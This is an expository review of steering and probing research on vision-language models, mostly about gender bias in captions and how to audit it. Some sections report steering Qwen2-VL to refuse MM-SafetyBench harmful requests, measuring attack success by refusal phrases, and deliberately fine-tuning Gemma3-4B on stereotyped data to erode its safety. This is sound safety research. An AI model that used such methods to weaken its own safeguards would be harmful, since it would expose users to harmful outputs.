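In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) show how far a model's outputs can diverge from the concepts in its hidden states. They generated images of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, so that nothing in the picture revealed the person's gender. For each visual token, they used Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens method to find the 20 nearest entries in a balanced list of male and female words. The token's score runs from −1, if all 20 are male, to +1, if all are female.

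When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender, so these descriptions alone would have shown no bias. When asked to guess the person's gender, all four called the hairdresser male in 88–97% of images. Reading only the middle layers would have led to the wrong prediction, because the hidden states there leaned female for hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, and this lean faded or reversed before the last layer.

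Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared Qwen2-VL-7B before and after instruction tuning. The female lean faded in both versions, but less in the untuned one, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing pattern. Someone who audited only the tuned model could easily have attributed the whole effect to tuning.

The scores depend on the LatentLens projection, and they correlated only moderately (0.52) with a separately trained gender classifier. Interventions give better evidence that the internal gender lean affects the model's answers. Removing a gender direction from the visual tokens at middle layers made "female" answers less frequent. Adding a female direction changed a default answer of "male" to "female", while adding a random vector did not.

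### Coarse and fine-grained steering

Adding a vector to hidden states while a model runs is called steering:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha s$$

The weights stay the same, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Khayatan and colleagues define two kinds of steering vector. For *coarse steering*, they collect hidden states $b_i$ from examples with the desired output and $a_i$ from other examples, then subtract the averages:

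$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i$$

For *fine-grained steering*, they split the states into concepts and take the vector from one concept to another:

$$s_{ij} = u_j - u_i$$

If K-means extracts only one concept from each set, fine-grained steering is the same as coarse steering. The hidden states used for steering all come from the same model, whereas a concept shift vector uses states from both the base and fine-tuned models.

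In LLaVA, 50 examples were enough to change answers by steering, and the effect levelled off after about 500. Steering worked best at the last layer for short answers and at layer 20 for captions. Khayatan and colleagues normally steered every token. Steering only the generated tokens did little for short answers unless they also steered the last token of the prompt. This makes sense, because the model chooses the first word of its answer at that position.

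### Making captions gender-neutral

Khayatan and colleagues used both methods to replace words such as "man" and "girl" in COCO captions with neutral ones such as "person" and "child". For the fine-grained version, they found five gendered and five neutral concepts and steered each gendered concept towards the nearest neutral one.

| Model | Gendered captions | Made neutral, coarse | Made neutral, fine-grained |
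|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 (29%) | 632 (80%) |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 (29%) | 315 (39%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 134 (14%) | 300 (32%) |

Fine-grained steering worked better in all three models, but the margin was wide only in LLaVA. Some of its advantage may come from timing, since it applies a vector according to the kind of word the model is generating.

These results show that steering can remove gendered words, but not that it removes bias. Khayatan and colleagues computed the vectors using gendered examples only from images where a human caption was gendered too, so "man" is often an accurate description of the picture. A test of debiasing would count the gendered words that the picture doesn't support.

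The published examples also lose details unrelated to gender. In one, "a man in a red jacket" becomes "a skier", and the fine-grained caption omits the jacket and adds trees in the background. In another, a boy in pyjamas becomes a child, and the caption no longer mentions the pyjamas. Both examples count as successes when the measure is the number of gendered words.

### Changing "yes" to "no"

The side effects are easier to measure on VQAv2, whose questions fall into yes/no, number and "other" types. Khayatan and colleagues computed a vector from "yes" answers to "no" answers and applied it to every question. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after steering.

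| Model | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.82 → 69.03 | 58.47 → 56.82 | 71.10 → 68.99 |
| Idefics2 | 93.77 → 64.96 | 62.57 → 61.47 | 73.77 → 62.24 |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.20 → 64.96 | 77.31 → 58.37 | 74.67 → 40.83 |

The drop on yes/no questions is expected, because the vector is meant to turn correct "yes" answers into "no". In LLaVA, it changed 828 answers and had little effect on other question types. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy on other questions fell by almost half. The number of yes/no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034, while "other" answers fell from 2,343 to 1,176. Qwen2-VL was apparently answering "no" to questions such as "What colour is the sign?"

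The vector for Qwen2-VL therefore seems to have captured a general tendency to answer "no" as well as the difference between "no" and "yes". The choice of layer may also have contributed, since Khayatan and colleagues steered LLaVA at the last layer, Qwen2-VL at layer 23 and Idefics2 at layer 25. Other vectors reduced accuracy less. For example, changing "white" to "black" in Qwen2-VL lowered accuracy on number questions by only 0.9 points.

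Steering can also imitate the effect of fine-tuning on a topic. Without using a place-tuned model, a coarse vector towards place captions raised the number of LLaVA captions with place words from 430 to 796. It also lowered the number with colour words from 1,309 to 1,077. At strengths well above 1, caption quality fell sharply, and the model sometimes repeated only one or two words from the target style.

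### Making the model refuse harmful requests

Qwen2-VL refuses harmful requests more often when they appear in text than in an image. Of 733 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful image-and-text prompts, it failed to refuse 358 when given the harmful image and 105 when the text stated the request beside a blank image. Khayatan and colleagues computed a vector from the hidden states for image requests the model didn't refuse to those for text requests it did refuse. Adding this vector at layer 19 reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 5%.

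An attack counts as successful if the response contains none of a long list of phrases, such as "I cannot" or "not ethical". This measure can overcount or undercount successful attacks. It counted 732 of 733 Idefics2 responses as successful attacks, although Khayatan and colleagues explain that Idefics2 tends to stay safe by giving unrelated answers. A response that calls an activity unethical and then explains how to do it counts as a refusal.

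To check that the steered model was still helpful, they asked it how to *prevent* the activities in the images. The number of responses without a refusal phrase fell only from 100 to 97, and the other three still contained useful instructions. The vector therefore doesn't seem to make the model refuse everything. But it also includes the difference between an image with writing and a blank one, so some of the effect could come from the model using the image less.

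### Random vectors and vectors for each input

These experiments need a random-vector control like the one in a later study by several of the same researchers. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan et al., 2025) added a random vector to LLaVA's hidden states, with the same length as the study's steering vectors. On MM-SafetyBench, this lowered the average share of responses that a safety classifier rated unsafe by a third, from 0.276 to 0.183, so even a random change to the hidden states can evidently make harmful answers rarer. The drop from 45 to 5 on Qwen2-VL is much larger, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it, but measuring how much it does explain would require testing a random vector on that model.

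The random vector had no such effect on a more specific target behaviour, which was recommending a human expert in response to questions about law, money or health. LLaVA did this in 25.0% of cases without steering, 22.4% with the random vector and 39.5% with the study's own method. A behaviour that noise is unlikely to produce is therefore a better test of whether a direction has a particular meaning.

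*Learning to Steer* also questions the use of one fixed vector for every input. For each training example, Parekh and colleagues add a desired and an undesired answer to the prompt and subtract the resulting hidden states. They then train a small network to predict this difference from the input alone, because the correct answer isn't available when the model is in use. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, applying the average difference to every input lowered LLaVA's accuracy on all three subsets by 0.6 to 1.9 points, while the predicted differences raised it by 2.2 to 3.6 points. The right correction depends on which object the model might wrongly report, and averaging mixes these corrections.

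On the safety test, the predicted vectors reduced the unsafe share to 0.082, but a fixed vector computed from a single set of refusal prompts reduced it nearly as much, to 0.089. The predicted vectors also lowered response quality from 6.92 to 6.56 on a scale of 0 to 9. So if an average vector fails to change an output, the concept may still affect it in ways that differ between images.

### Directions from text and from image pairs

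Steering vectors can come from text as well as images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) computed vectors in text-only language backbones and added them to the multimodal models built from those backbones. For spatial relations, they averaged the hidden states of the relevant words in a small set of sentences and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences.

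This averaging method raised accuracy on questions about spatial relations from 76.0% to 83.3% in PaliGemma2-3B and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3. Prompt engineering changed these scores by −2.0 and +2.0 points, respectively. For counting, the largest gain was 3.3 points. The abstract attributes this gain to the averaging method, but the detailed results show it for vectors from sparse autoencoders. The reported percentages all fit a test set of 150 questions. If the set was that size, the 7.3-point gain would equal 11 questions. A few combinations of method and tokens lowered accuracy, by up to 2 points.

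This transfer could be useful in a bias audit. If a gender direction were computed from sentences about men and women, the backgrounds and clothing in the images under study couldn't affect it. The researcher would still need to check that the direction works in both the base and fine-tuned models.

Some concepts are also easier to steer than others. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from 100 pairs of images with and without a concept. They added each vector to six models and checked whether the generated text named the concept. At the best layer, the average success rate was 75% for emotions, 59% for physical objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice or danger. Steering worked for objects at only a few layers, while the weaker effects for abstract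 concepts were spread across more layers. A failed attempt to steer "danger" at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that concept.

Deng and colleagues also report that subtracting a concept can keep it out of the text while the model's internal activations for it rise. A caption that no longer contains "man" could come from a model that still represents the person as male. Anyone who uses the hidden states directly, for example to rank images in a search engine, may still get biased results.

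### Bias introduced by fine-tuning

The steering experiments of Khayatan and colleagues compare sets of examples within a single model. They demonstrate control over the model's outputs, but they can't show that fine-tuning caused a bias, because they don't include the base model. Showing that requires measuring bias in both the base and fine-tuned models.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) deliberately introduced bias into Gemma3-4B by fine-tuning it on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked 250 ordinary questions about COCO images, sampled three responses to each, and had another model score the worst one for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average rose from 1.37 before fine-tuning to 70.71 after. On text-only prompts it reached 41.19, so a test without images would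 have missed much of the increase. The score measures harmfulness in general, not racial bias specifically.

Gulati and Raval report that data with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12. But they give the same figure, with the same margin of error, for a smaller LoRA update trained on entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error.

They then tried to undo the change by steering, subtracting the global shift between the two models from the fine-tuned model's states. At a strength of 1, this should roughly restore the base model's average at the steered layer. At 1.1, it removed only 22% of the increase in the score, leaving it at about 55. A strength of 1.7 at layer 20 worked best, removing 29% of the increase and bringing the score to 50.36. At layer 25, the same strength left the score at 69.09, probably because it made the responses less coherent. Further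 training on harmless examples lowered the score more than steering did, to 40.79.

The average difference between the models therefore has some causal effect on their behaviour but accounts for only part of the change. Fine-tuned weights in later layers can add the change back, and the change may also differ between inputs. The main results don't include a random vector for comparison. Steering in the opposite direction made the responses worse, with a score of 79.17 at layer 20, and subtracting too little can't explain that result.

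Fine-tuning can also reduce bias. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that training on counterfactual examples reduced a gender gap by 6%. It also reports that the vision encoder was more biased than the text component in CLIP, while the reverse was true in PaliGemma 2. If the vision encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, its bias is the same in both the base and fine-tuned models, so comparing them won't reveal it.

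Some papers use "bias" in a different sense. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) studies models that rely too much on text and too little on the image, and traces this partly to instruction and preference tuning. This could indirectly lead to social bias if a model chooses "man" because the word often follows "construction site" rather than because of anything in the picture.

### An audit for "person"

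The following audit combines parts of these published studies but isn't itself a published result. Suppose a developer suspects that fine-tuning LLaVA on place captions has made it call people "man" when the picture doesn't show their gender.

The usual filter keeps images for which the model outputs "person", so it would drop every image where fine-tuning changed "person" to "man". The developer therefore selects images by their human-written captions and gives both models the same neutral opening, such as "A photo of a". The hidden state at the last position of this opening shows how each model represents the person before it generates a noun.

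**Comparing concepts.** The developer fits a dictionary to the base model and has someone label its concepts as gendered, place-laden or neither, without knowing how the fine-tuned model uses them. If $G$ is the set of gendered concepts and $k(m)$ is the concept assigned to image $m$, the share of images with a gendered concept is

$$p_G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[k(m) \in G]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The developer computes this share for both models, and the equivalent share for place-laden concepts.

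Suppose that among 1,000 images, 300 have a gendered concept in the base model and 380 have one in the fine-tuned model, because 130 images gained one and 50 lost theirs. If gains and losses were equally likely, a net change of 80 would be about six standard errors from zero ($80/\sqrt{130+50}$), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The change should also be larger than the variation caused by refitting the dictionary.

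Semi-NMF is a better choice than K-means for this step. K-means assigns each image only one concept, so a rise in place-related concepts could hide a rise in gendered ones.

Both models then write their own captions for the same images, choosing the most probable word at each step. The developer counts gendered words separately for images where the person's gender is visible and images where it isn't. In the second group, any gendered word is unsupported by the image.

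General test scores can't replace this count. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that gendered examples in the prompt shifted bias in captions and pronouns, but not in visual question answering, and that standard quality scores did not detect the shift. A forced choice between "male" and "female" is also useful, because a model that writes neutral captions can still default strongly to one gender. If a model refuses to answer, an alternative is the test in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which attaches the photograph as context about the user, asks about something else, and checks whether the answers vary with the person shown. All 20 models tested in that paper still showed gender and racial bias.

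**Steering along the suspected direction.** Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 that points from the base model's average state before neutral nouns to its average state before gendered ones. Let $g$ be the global shift from the base to the fine-tuned model. Both should come from the layer where the steering will take place, which should be earlier than the last, such as layer 20. Subtracting all of $g$ would also undo changes in caption style and everything else that moved. To test the gender hypothesis, the developer removes only the part of the shift that lies along $d$:

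$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(g^\top d)\,d$$

If $q$ is the percentage of captions with an unsupported gendered word, the share of the difference that steering removes is

$$R = \frac{q_{\text{fine-tuned}} - q_{\text{steered}}}{q_{\text{fine-tuned}} - q_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the base model uses such words in 12% of captions. The results for the fine-tuned model might look like this:

| Vector subtracted | Captions with an unsupported gendered word | Difference removed |
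|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% |
| Gender part of the shift | 18% | 67% |
| Random vector of the same length | 29% | 6% |
| Whole shift | 15% | 83% |

This pattern would support the hypothesis. If subtracting the gender part had removed only 5% of the extra gendered words and subtracting the whole shift had removed 83%, those words would probably come from something else, such as a new caption style. Adding the gender part to the base model is a useful second test, since it should make unsupported gendered words more common.

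The developer should compute the vectors on one set of images and count words on another. The steered captions must still mention the person and describe the rest of the picture correctly, because a model that stops mentioning people would remove the difference in word counts without becoming less biased. The developer can also check accuracy on unrelated questions, as when removing sparse-autoencoder features.

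If steering fails to reduce the difference, the hypothesis may still be right. The developer could have steered at the wrong layer, or the effect could vary too much between images for one vector to capture. If steering succeeds, the direction affects what the fine-tuned model writes, but the place captions didn't necessarily cause the difference. To check whether they did, the developer can repeat the audit on a control model fine-tuned on random captions.
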